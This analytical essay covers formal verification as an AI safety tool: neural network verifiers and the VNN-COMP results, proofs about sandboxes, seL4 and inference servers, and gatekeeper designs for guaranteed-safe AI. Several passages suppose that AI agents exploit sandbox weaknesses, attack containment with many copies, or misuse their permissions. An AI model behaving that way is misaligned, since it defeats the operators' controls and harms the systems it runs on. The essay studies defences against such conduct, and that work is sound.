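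Amazon's senior recruits came mostly from other companies. Byron Cook, who founded its automated reasoning group, had worked at Microsoft Research and also taught at University College London. Rustan Leino, who created the verification language Dafny, and Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, both came from Microsoft Research. John Harrison, who wrote the proof assistant HOL Light, had worked on verifying chips at Intel. Universities therefore lost fewer teachers than one might assume from this list, though Amazon's hiring didn't create new specialists either.

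Some specialists work in both universities and industry. Zhong Shao of Yale and Ronghui Gu of Columbia founded CertiK while remaining professors, and the Amazon Scholars scheme lets academics work part-time for the company. Such arrangements take up teaching time, but they introduce students to industrial problems and perhaps lead to jobs afterwards.

These are famous people, and companies may recruit less experienced staff differently. The best test would be to follow everyone who joined a verification team over ten years and record what they did before. The field is growing if most were new graduates or retrained software engineers, but if most were professors or came from rival teams, companies are only redistributing a fixed number of specialists. Salaries that rise quickly while the number of new doctorates stays flat would also suggest a shortage, whereas a rise in both would suggest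 that more people are training to meet demand.

On current evidence, companies clearly want these skills, so the weak demand that experts complained about in 2020 explains a shortage less well now than it did then. It is less certain that universities can meet the new demand, especially in the United States, where grants for doctoral students have become harder to win just as company interest has grown.

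### Knowledge representation under other names

Specialists in knowledge representation face a different market, where their main commercial products are ontologies and knowledge graphs. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the concepts in a subject and how they are related, for example that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. A knowledge graph is a network of facts, such as which company owns which factory. Google has used one since 2012 to answer questions about people and places, and hospitals use medical ontologies so that a term has the same meaning in different record systems.

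Companies that need these products do hire people to build them, but the job titles can be misleading. Much of the work on a knowledge graph is collecting data, removing duplicates and keeping a database running. An engineer can do this well without knowing how to prove that a set of definitions is consistent, or choose a logic in which a computer can answer questions in a reasonable time. Neo4j, which sells databases for knowledge graphs, raised $325 million in 2021. That investment shows that companies value connected data, but it is weak evidence of demand for logicians.

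Knowledge representation is also in a weaker position than formal methods for public funding. NSF's general computing call has no separate programme for it, so a proposal would most naturally go to Robust Intelligence, the programme for intelligent systems, where it would compete with machine learning proposals. Verification proposals compete mainly with research on software and hardware, so a surge of interest in neural networks puts less direct pressure on them.

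ARIA's programme needs some expertise in knowledge representation. Ammann wants a common formal language for describing very different systems, and lists health records and scientific knowledge bases among the possible applications. ARIA presents this as mathematical modelling, so a search for grants or jobs in "knowledge representation" would miss it. The field may be doing better than such searches suggest, with its ideas still used in databases, medicine and verification while AI departments hire fewer people to teach them.

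### Whether governments should fund less popular methods

The OECD essay gives general reasons for spending public money on a range of approaches to AI. Researchers have more ideas to combine, as AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search. The field can also serve users whom the leading approach suits badly, such as schools that lack large datasets or hospitals that need to see how a system reached its decision. And if the leading approach turns out to have a serious defect, other methods are ready for use.

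The OECD mainly recommends strengthening public research, since universities study a wider range of topics than companies. It wants more funding, training, data and computing power for them, and asks funders to give special attention to projects outside deep learning and to be patient when they fail. It also suggests new benchmarks that reward qualities such as low energy use, and public projects in areas where deep learning works less well. Regulation could make companies pay for harms such as pollution, giving them a reason to look for alternatives.

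Some of these proposals could easily fail to achieve their aim. Giving universities more computing power would probably produce more deep learning research, because that research needs it most. Giving leading universities more money would not guarantee variety either, since some of them work on about as narrow a range of topics as the companies do. A grant that requires a formal methods specialist on the team, as NSF's archived programme did, supports the specialism much more directly.

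The main objection is that officials can't tell which alternatives deserve support. Japan's government tried to pick one in 1982, when it launched the Fifth Generation project to build computers for logic programming, and spent roughly $400 million on it over about ten years. The project trained many researchers, but ordinary computers improved faster than its specialised machines, and the products it promised never took over the market. The OECD admits that policy makers need more expertise to choose well, and that concentrating on deep learning might save researchers from wasting effort on dead ends.

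OECD's reply is that an investor who can't predict the future doesn't put everything into one company. The comparison is useful, but it makes the choice harder in one respect, because the best alternative may not be the one most likely to succeed. In a made-up example, deep learning has an 80 per cent chance of giving adequate safety assurance by itself. Method A is closely related to it. A works 90 per cent of the time when deep learning does, but only 10 per cent of the time when deep learning fails. Method B uses proof, and works 40 per cent of the time in either case. A is the safer bet overall, with a 74 per cent chance of working against 40 per cent for B. But the alternative matters most when deep learning fails. The chance that deep learning fails and A works is

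0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02,

while for B it is

0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

As insurance, B is four times as good as A. A review panel that asks only which proposal is more likely to succeed would fund A. To choose B, its members would have to judge how each method would perform in a situation that hasn't happened yet, and critics say officials can't make that kind of judgement.

The objection is weaker for formal methods than for most alternatives. Intel and Amazon have spent their own money on verification for years, so a government doesn't need to guess whether it is useful. But the government does have to explain why taxpayers should pay when companies are willing to. The best answer is that companies pay for specialists but have little reason to train them, because competitors can hire them away once they are good. By that argument, public money should go first to doctoral places and courses. NSF expected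 its programme, now closed, to spend at most $500,000 a year on teaching material.

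## Proving properties of a neural network

Training more verification specialists helps AI safety only if some safety work needs them. The most direct use of their skills would be to prove properties of a trained network. Such a proof usually shows that the output stays within some limit for every input in a given region. For example, it might show that a network still gives "stop sign" the highest score for every picture that differs from a particular photo of a stop sign by at most one brightness step per pixel. This property, called local robustness, is the most widely studied, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026).

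A neural network is a fixed formula, so anyone who has its parameters can calculate its output. In an ordinary program, a programmer wrote each part for a reason, so a specialist can prove something about each part and combine the results. Nobody wrote the parts of a network, so a verifier usually has to analyze the whole formula at once.

### A network with two units

Most networks in this research use ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that both lie between −1 and 1, and the output

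y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

An engineer wants to prove that y is never more than 3. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU returns at most 2, and y is at most 4. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The first ReLU returns 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both return 2 at once.

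Splitting the problem by whether each ReLU is active, meaning that its input is positive, gives four cases:

| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | y equals | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2 and the property holds. The proof depends as much on the algebra as on the splitting, because the x₂ terms cancel when both units are active. Interval arithmetic cannot use this cancellation because it has already replaced the terms with ranges.

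Each extra unit can double the number of cases, so a network with n units can have 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. In a small region, many units are always active or always inactive, so the verifier has to split only the rest.

Accepting loose bounds to avoid the splits doesn't work well either, because the bounds get looser with every layer. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced part of a tighter method with interval arithmetic on networks that read handwritten digits. The bounds hardly changed for a two-layer network, but they moved by up to 6 for four layers and by nearly 800 for six.

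### Solvers and the worst case

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, adapted an SMT solver to this problem. It first treats the values before and after each ReLU as unrelated and solves the remaining linear equations. It then repairs the pairs of values that break the ReLU rule and splits a unit into two cases only if the repairs keep failing. Given enough time, it either proves the property or finds an input that violates it.

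Proving a property of a neural network may take a very long time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount that the Reluplex paper showed the problem to be NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that have resisted fast solutions for decades.

The proof works by turning logic puzzles into networks. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ can only be 0 (false) or 1 (true). Then

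1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if neither is, so it calculates "x₁ or x₂". By combining such pieces, a researcher can build a network for any formula that a SAT solver might face. Finding out whether the network can produce a certain output then means finding out whether the formula can be true.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. SAT solvers face the same obstacle, but engineers still use them on industrial problems with millions of variables. So the result doesn't rule out practical verification, but it is a good reason to doubt that hiring more experts would produce a method that always works.

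### Linear bounds with branching

The best current verifiers enclose each ReLU between straight lines. If a ReLU's input z lies between −2 and 2, its output never rises above the line z/2 + 1. Using that line for both units in the example gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel again, because the bounds are still formulas in the original inputs. This proves that y is at most 3 without any splitting.

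Proving that y is at most 2.5 does require splitting, but into three cases instead of four. If the first unit is inactive, the line for the second gives a limit of 2, so the verifier doesn't need to split the second unit. If the first unit is active, the verifier has to split the second, and both of those cases have a limit of 2. In a large network, one good bound can save the verifier from examining millions of further cases.

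The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose current team is at the University of Illinois, combines linear bounds with branching. α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the program adjusts by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's parameters. β stands for extra variables that build the effect of each split into the bound, so the program doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem for each case. It gives the same definite answer as Reluplex if it runs to the end, but returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

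The software library behind α,β-CROWN can process up to hundreds of thousands of cases at once on a graphics chip. Traditional logic solvers run badly on these chips, but verification researchers have avoided this problem by turning most of the work into matrix multiplication.

### Adding noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the network's internal structure altogether. A program adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out how stable that answer is in 2019. If it comes up with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change to the input smaller than

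R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the values below it. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

R is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a colour picture made of 150,528 values between 0 and 1, an attacker could change one value by nearly a third of the scale without altering the answer. An attacker who changed all the values equally could change each by about 0.0008, roughly a fifth of the smallest brightness step.

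This method works on networks of any size, provided there is enough computing power to run them many times. Its guarantee is weaker in two ways. It applies to the majority answer, not to the network's answer on a single run, and it holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 per cent, because p has to be estimated by sampling.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare their verifiers each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong result.

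α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year from 2021 to 2024. It settled 94 per cent of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a lot between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
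| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, show how much verification methods have improved. Early runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the three best tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of under two minutes per task.

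VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition. Leading AI companies rarely publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

The type of calculation a network performs is a bigger obstacle to verification than its number of parameters. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, although some of these properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. It failed on 77 tasks about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters, though the organisers had removed the easy cases from the transformer test. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply calculated values by one another, which is harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The transformers in the competition had two or three layers and classified only about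 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. That could be a real advance or a bug, and it is hard to tell which from this test because its makers had removed nearly all the tasks with known counterexamples. Ten of ACT's results on other tests were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one such result.

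The regions can also be tiny. In a test based on indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for such a small movement may be a useful step towards proofs for larger ones, but we can infer almost nothing from it about a robot that rolls across a room.

Developers can make proofs easier by training networks with verification in mind, but this usually makes the networks less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, a co-organiser of the competition, trained classifiers this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. One of them got 84 per cent of the pictures right, while ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent. α,β-CROWN could prove that it stayed right on 66 per cent of the pictures under changes of up to two brightness steps. A classifier trained for changes of up to eight steps got only 57 per cent right, and the proven share fell to 35 per cent.

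Most of these proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) therefore tests verifiers on the code that performs a network's calculations. Proofs about this code are the strictest kind, but they cover the smallest networks. The largest network in the paper's 912 examples has 170,000 parameters, far fewer than VGG-16.

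### One prompt at a time

Language models are also hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every one. It concludes that practical verification needs sets of inputs with a structure that a proof can use, such as all the sentences that follow a simple grammar.

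In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) narrowed the problem to one prompt at a time. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, so their tool can explore the most likely replies and add up their probabilities. If it has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 0.70 and unacceptable ones with 0.12, the remaining 0.18 belongs to replies it hasn't explored. The chance of an acceptable reply must therefore lie between 0.70 and 0.88.

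This approach works on much larger models than rival tools can handle. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, and one prompt took about two minutes. They classed a prompt as risky if the chance of an acceptable reply was below 90 per cent. They gave Llama 3.3, the largest model, 300 prompts designed to produce insecure code. The tool proved that 155 were risky and 25 were safe, and left 120 undecided.

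However, the replies were at most 32 tokens long, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. AI agents may write many thousands of tokens on a task. The guarantee for one prompt also doesn't apply to another that differs by one word. Wadhwa and colleagues partly address this by sampling prompts at random and estimating what share are risky, but this reintroduces the statistical uncertainty that proofs are supposed to remove.

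### "Harmless" is not a condition on outputs

Unlimited computing power would not solve a more basic problem, which is that a verifier needs a specification and nobody knows how to write one for "harmless". Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. They checked for toxic replies with Detoxify, an existing classifier that is itself a neural network. Their proofs are therefore about what Detoxify would accept, and Detoxify becomes part of the trusted base although nobody has proved its judgements right.

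Human intentions are hard to state precisely, which affects every kind of formal proof. The problem is especially severe for a general-purpose assistant, because people can ask it for almost anything. Neither more capable verifiers nor more people who know how to build them would fix this.

Many useful requirements are much narrower than "harmless". In the aircraft example, an engineer can state which turn the network must not recommend when another plane is in a certain position. The sentence filters in the competition detect when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. A proof that rephrasing the question doesn't fool the filter would be valuable. But so far, such proofs leave out the larger language model that turns each sentence into the 30 numbers the filter takes as input. A counterexample is also a list of numbers, which may not correspond to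 any real sentence.

When a network's task is hard to define, engineers can sometimes specify the behavior of the whole system instead. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but the designers of an automatic braking system can require the car to keep a minimum distance from anything in front of it. They can then work out which mistakes by the vision network would cause the car to violate that requirement, and look for those mistakes.

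Proving that a car controlled by a neural network will not crash requires a mathematical model of the brakes and the surroundings, including other drivers, as well as a verifier for the network. If the model places no limits on what other drivers can do, a crash is always possible and the proof fails, but if it rules out too much, the proof may succeed while ignoring real dangers. Choosing the right assumptions takes knowledge of traffic and cars as well as logic.

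*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies selected from 916 papers dated 2020 to mid-2025. Several of the studies are about small controllers. In one, Genin and colleagues took the situations in which two aircraft might collide, divided them into small blocks, and used an SMT solver to find the blocks where a network's commanded acceleration was always safe. The result is a map of where the proof succeeds, which an engineer could use to decide when a simpler system should take over.

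Newcomb and Ochoa found three persistent problems: methods that don't scale to large models, too little integration with training, and few tests in the real world. The number of papers a year stayed fairly steady while machine learning as a whole grew quickly. But the 46 papers their search found are a poor estimate of the field's size, since the search required words such as "safety-critical" and left out cybersecurity. Even so, it's a little worrying that real-world testing is still rare for small controllers, where the requirements are clear and the verifiers often work.

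### Experts or difficulty

Few people build network verifiers. The 11 teams in the 2026 competition named 34 members, though many researchers in the field didn't enter. Building a verifier takes different skills from those a traditional logic course teaches. A developer of α,β-CROWN needs linear algebra, optimisation and graphics chip programming, all of which deep learning researchers learn. Someone on the team also has to know how solvers search and how to ensure that a bound is never wrong, but the work makes little use of proof assistants.

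More specialists would certainly help with some problems, such as the design of the specification language. For years the competition used one without a precise grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and the programs differed in subtle ways. The language also couldn't express some requirements, so the designers of a power grid test had to build trigonometric functions into the network itself. A new version fixed many of these problems in 2026. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues had argued for this kind of work in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025).

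Formal methods specialists could also reduce the number of wrong results. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. A bug in a large, fast verifier would then matter much less, because only the small checker would have to be correct.

Building a competitive verifier now seems to take few people. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verifier competition, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. Bak has built verifiers for years and helps organise the competition, so this doesn't show that a beginner could have done it. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that one researcher entered as a baseline, settled 46 per cent of the tasks.

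For frontier models, the difficulty of the problem is clearly a tighter limit than the shortage of experts. Doubling the number of experts would not supply a definition of "harmless", and in the worst case, doubling the available computing power lets a verifier split only one more ReLU. A new idea could change this, as better methods did for the aircraft networks, and having more researchers would make such an idea more likely. But AI companies could not get a proof that their best model is safe just by hiring today's specialists.

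A shortage of experts is a more plausible limit on verifying small networks in aircraft, cars and medical devices. The verifier may be free to download, but someone still has to decide which property to prove, whether the range of inputs covered is large enough to matter, and whether the proof applies to the deployed software. A company without such an expert could easily prove the wrong thing.

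## Proving properties of the software and safeguards around a model

A language model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until other software runs it. A server loads the numbers onto graphics chips, passes in users' messages and sends back the replies. If the model works as an agent, more software decides whether to carry out the actions it proposes, such as editing a file or making a payment. This surrounding software is ordinary code, so specialists can prove properties of it with the methods they use on other programs, even though nobody can write a specification for a harmless model.

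The table gives an example for each main component. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where an agent can run code, an inference server is software that runs a model for its users, and a compiler turns source code into machine instructions.

| Component | Something worth proving | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Code inside it can reach only the files and addresses on a list | Someone puts the wrong address on the list |
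| Access control | Nobody can copy the model's parameters without two people's approval | Both people are in on the theft |
| Inference server | One customer's messages never change another customer's replies | The model gives a harmful reply |
| Compiler | The machine instructions have the same effect as the source code | The source code is wrong |
| Chip | It carries out every instruction as its manual describes | A thief works out secrets from its power use |
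| Check on an agent's actions | The agent can't pay out more than $500 a day | The agent pays $500 to a fraudster |

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Its reasons include that people cannot fully monitor what agents do, and that agents might exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on.

Unlike testing, a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of, which makes it especially useful against a clever opponent. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* applies this point to superintelligent systems. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data, and an attacker uses the overspill to take control. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes most security vulnerabilities to memory faults like this.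 If a specialist proves that every write stays inside its space, no overflow attack can work.

Some verification projects aim for much less than a full proof of correctness. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) uses the solver Z3 to look for arithmetic faults in sandbox software, such as the overflow in the absolute-value function. A sandbox that passes could still have a fault in its permission rules. But partial checks take less work than a full proof, and AI has reduced that work further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

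### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system controls memory and hardware, so an attacker who takes it over controls every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a minimal kernel that keeps programs apart, lets them exchange messages along permitted channels, and leaves jobs such as storing files to other programs. In 2009 its developers in Australia completed a proof that its C code does what its specification requires.

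seL4's developers used a technique called refinement. The top-level specification describes what each operation must achieve, a more detailed one describes how, and the C code implements it. The developers proved that each lower level does only what the level above allows, so the C code can't behave in any way the top level rules out. Later proofs showed that a program on seL4 cannot read or change another program's data without permission.

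This took a lot of work for a small program. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports 8,700 lines of C and around 165,000 lines of refinement proof, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. The developers put the total effort at about 20 person-years, roughly nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. At $250,000 a year for each specialist, 20 person-years would cost $5 million.

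Linux has more than 30 million lines of code. Even if the cost rose only in proportion to size, verifying it by the same methods would take

30,000,000 / 8,700 × 20 ≈ 69,000 person-years.

The real figure could be far worse. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large developments which suggests that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved. Changing verified software also takes a lot of work. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, updating the proofs took about a person-year.

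Compilers can take less work to verify. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has about 32,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of compiler code, a little over five to one.

The seL4 proof also assumes that the chip works as described and that the code that starts the machine is correct. The proofs don't model time, so they cannot rule out attacks like Spectre, disclosed in 2018, in which a program infers another's secrets from how long certain operations take. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) still describes formal methods as the "gold standard" for high assurance, and it is hard to think of another approach that offers as much.

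### The helicopter that hackers couldn't take over

DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017, tested whether a small amount of verified code could protect a large system. One of its vehicles was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. At the start, a red team of hackers working for the programme could take over the helicopter's computers fairly easily.

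The engineers verified only part of the software on board. They ran the mission computer's software on top of seL4 and rewrote critical code, such as the part that handles commands from the ground, in languages designed to prevent memory faults. Less important software, including an ordinary Linux system for the camera, stayed unverified in its own compartment.

The red team then had six weeks with the new version, and the engineers gave them control of the camera's compartment from the start. They could crash the software in that compartment but could not break out of it or disturb the flight. Ammann, who runs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, cites HACMS as evidence that the approach works in principle, but adds that the effort needed to prove a system correct has scaled badly with the system's size.

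HACMS is an encouraging precedent for sandboxes. An AI agent could take the place of the camera software, and its developers would not need to prove anything about the network inside. HACMS is a weaker precedent for agents that do useful work, because verified isolation protects best against systems that need very few permissions to do their job. The camera software never needed to steer the vehicle, but a company that asks an agent to maintain its servers has to let the agent change them, and the agent could misuse that permission without breaking out of its sandbox.

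The red team's failure is also weaker evidence of security than a proof. Six weeks of skilled human effort is a serious test, but future AI systems could attack for longer, with thousands of copies working at once. The proofs about seL4 would still hold, but the unproved code around it would be safe only as long as no attacker found a mistake.

### Inference servers, access rules and chips

An inference server has an unusually clean specification to verify against, as Donaldson points out, even though nobody can specify the network it runs. A transformer calculates its next token from the model's parameters and the tokens so far by an exact formula, and the server has to produce what that formula gives. The specification doesn't cover whether the token is wise or harmful.

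The difficulty comes from the tricks that make servers fast. With prefix caching, for example, a server stores its calculations for an opening that many messages share and reuses them. With continuous batching, it adds new requests to the group it is processing as soon as others finish. Both mix the work of different customers on the same chip, and a mistake could leak one customer's data to another. Donaldson's Keystone project, a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL funded by ARIA, aims to prove that a fast server with these features gives the same results as the simple formula.

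Someone still has to choose what the specification requires. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and batching can change the order. A specification that requires identical digits may rule out the fast methods, while one that allows small differences has to state how small. A proof that every token is correct would also not rule out a leak through prefix caching, where an unusually quick reply may reveal that another customer has already sent the same text.

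Verifying access control is closer to routine. AWS runs its cloud permissions on a formally verified authorization engine. Donaldson reports that its engineers have had trouble with brittle proofs. Solvers search by rules of thumb, so renaming a variable can make a proof fail that succeeded the day before. On the authorization engine, the problem grew with the codebase until it delayed releases. The broken proofs did not make the engine less safe, but repairing them required someone who understood the solver well enough.

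The checkers can be faulty as well. Chip designers use programs called equivalence checkers to confirm that a circuit matches its description before they approve it. Donaldson and colleagues tested several commercial checkers on designs whose correct behaviour they knew in advance. Some failed to prove true statements, and some could be led to "prove" false ones. An earlier project found fifty bugs in Frama-C by running it on randomly generated programs. Donaldson is not fully convinced that such bugs are dangerous in practice. That doubt seems reasonable, since an attacker would need a bug that happened to hide a real weakness.

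*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from the American research organisation RAND, combines several of these ideas into a design for a whole building. The computers would be divided into separate zones connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Formally verified protocols would govern what passes between zones. The design would limit connectivity, make software hard to change and require tight control over who enters. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and thinks organisations could build one now with proven technology.

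Few companies would accept those limits for a popular chatbot. They are more likely to verify one critical piece of a running system. Galois is attempting this with WireGuard, software that creates encrypted connections between computers. The project covers about 1,200 lines of the Linux version, which handle the exchange that sets up a connection. It will produce either a machine-checked proof or a detailed account of where the tools and the AI assistance fell short.

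### How experts rank this work

A June 2026 RAND study by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving also examined whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure" on which AI runs, according to Society Speaks' discussion page *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026).

In *Expert Survey*, an earlier study, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) compared formal verification with other kinds of safety research. They invited 515 researchers to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only areas they knew, from 1 to 5. A high importance score meant that solving the problem would greatly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. A high tractability score meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress.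 O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the 76 areas with enough answers.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 23 | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 44 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
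| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |

Formal verification scored poorly, but the experts gave very high importance scores to some of the things it could help secure. Access control had the largest gap between importance and tractability of any area. With only four raters, a one-point change in one person's answer would move either average by 0.25, so the exact figures mean little. Still, six of the ten largest gaps were in cybersecurity or infrastructure security.

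The low tractability scores may partly reflect the sum in the question. At seL4's cost, $10 million would pay for two proofs of that size, which isn't much progress towards securing a data centre. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes over several years. They also mention a shortage of researchers with the necessary skills across AI safety as a whole, but this doesn't establish a shortage of verification specialists.

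Experts disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about anything else. The importance ratings averaged 3.92. With that average, the published variance is possible only if seven or eight of the twelve raters gave the top score and three or four gave a 1 or a 2. Most raters therefore considered the work vital, while a minority thought it would do little to prevent a disaster.

The survey predates the rapid improvement in AI-written proofs, which has probably made verification more tractable. That improvement has less bearing on the importance scores, because a proof of the wrong property is no more useful when it is easier to produce.

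### Guaranteed-safe AI

The most ambitious plan extends proof from software to an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and fifteen others, proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

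A water tank shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that an AI system runs the pump, and the tank overflows above 10 metres. In the world model, the level h changes every minute by the amount pumped in, p, minus the amount customers use, d:

new level = h + p − d, where d is between 0 and 0.5 metres.

The specification is that the level must never exceed 10. A small program, the gatekeeper, sits between the AI and the pump and approves a proposed p only if

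h + p ≤ 10.

The proof has two steps. First, the level starts at 10 or below. Second, if the level is at or below 10 in one minute, it will be in the next, because customers never put water back and so the new level can't be higher than h + p. The tank therefore never overflows, whatever the AI proposes, and the proof is the same length however large the network is.

The design is harder if the level must also never fall below 1 metre. The gatekeeper then can't refuse every doubtful proposal, because leaving the pump off may let the tank run too low. The engineers need a backup rule that is always safe. Here, pumping 0.5 metres a minute whenever the level is below 1.5 metres, and leaving the pump off otherwise, would work. Ammann describes the same arrangement for larger systems, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and a proof about the three together. The tank's backup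 rule takes one line, but for a national power grid, finding a backup that is safe in every situation may be most of the work.

Now suppose the engineers forgot to include a storm drain that empties into the tank. The level is 10 metres, the pump is off, and rain adds 0.2 metres. The tank overflows even though the proof has no mistakes.

The engineers could replace certainty with a probability. If the chance that the world model is wrong in any given minute is at most one in a billion, the chance of at least one such minute in a year is at most

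525,600 × 0.000000001 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 0.05 per cent. The multiplication is safe, but the one in a billion has to come from knowledge of rain and drains. Logic can't supply it.

### Objections about the physical world

Andrew Dickson builds on this weakness in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, arguing that proofs are about symbols, while the most serious threats from AI involve parts of the world too complicated to describe accurately in symbols. A single number describes the tank's state, but nobody can completely measure the state of a city or a human body. In Dickson's example, to prove that an arbitrary piece of DNA is harmless, a verifier would have to simulate entire human bodies, each with an estimated 36 trillion cells, for years.

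Simulating a human body is hard because each cell contains billions of protein molecules, and biologists don't know all the rules by which they interact. One calculation can't describe such a cell, and a faster computer would not supply the missing rules. The number of cells is not the main obstacle. At one calculation per cell per simulated second, simulating ten years of a human body would take about 10²² calculations, which the fastest supercomputers could do in a few hours.

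A reader replied on the same page that the example is a straw man, because the proposal was to check narrower questions about whether somebody is using DNA synthesis to make something harmful, not to simulate bodies. For example, engineers could prove that a synthesis machine never starts unless a screening program has approved the order. That statement is about software and electronics, much like the ones about seL4.

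The reply makes the design defensible, but the design then guarantees much less. A proof about the machine does not establish that the screening program recognises every dangerous sequence. If someone designs a new virus that the program misses, the machine will make it and still meet its specification. Anyone with an older machine can avoid the check. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, claims that provably safe infrastructure could stop a bioterrorist attack of this kind at every stage, from the design of the virus to the drones that spread it. That depends on good specifications for each stage and almost universal use of the equipment, which the proofs do not provide.

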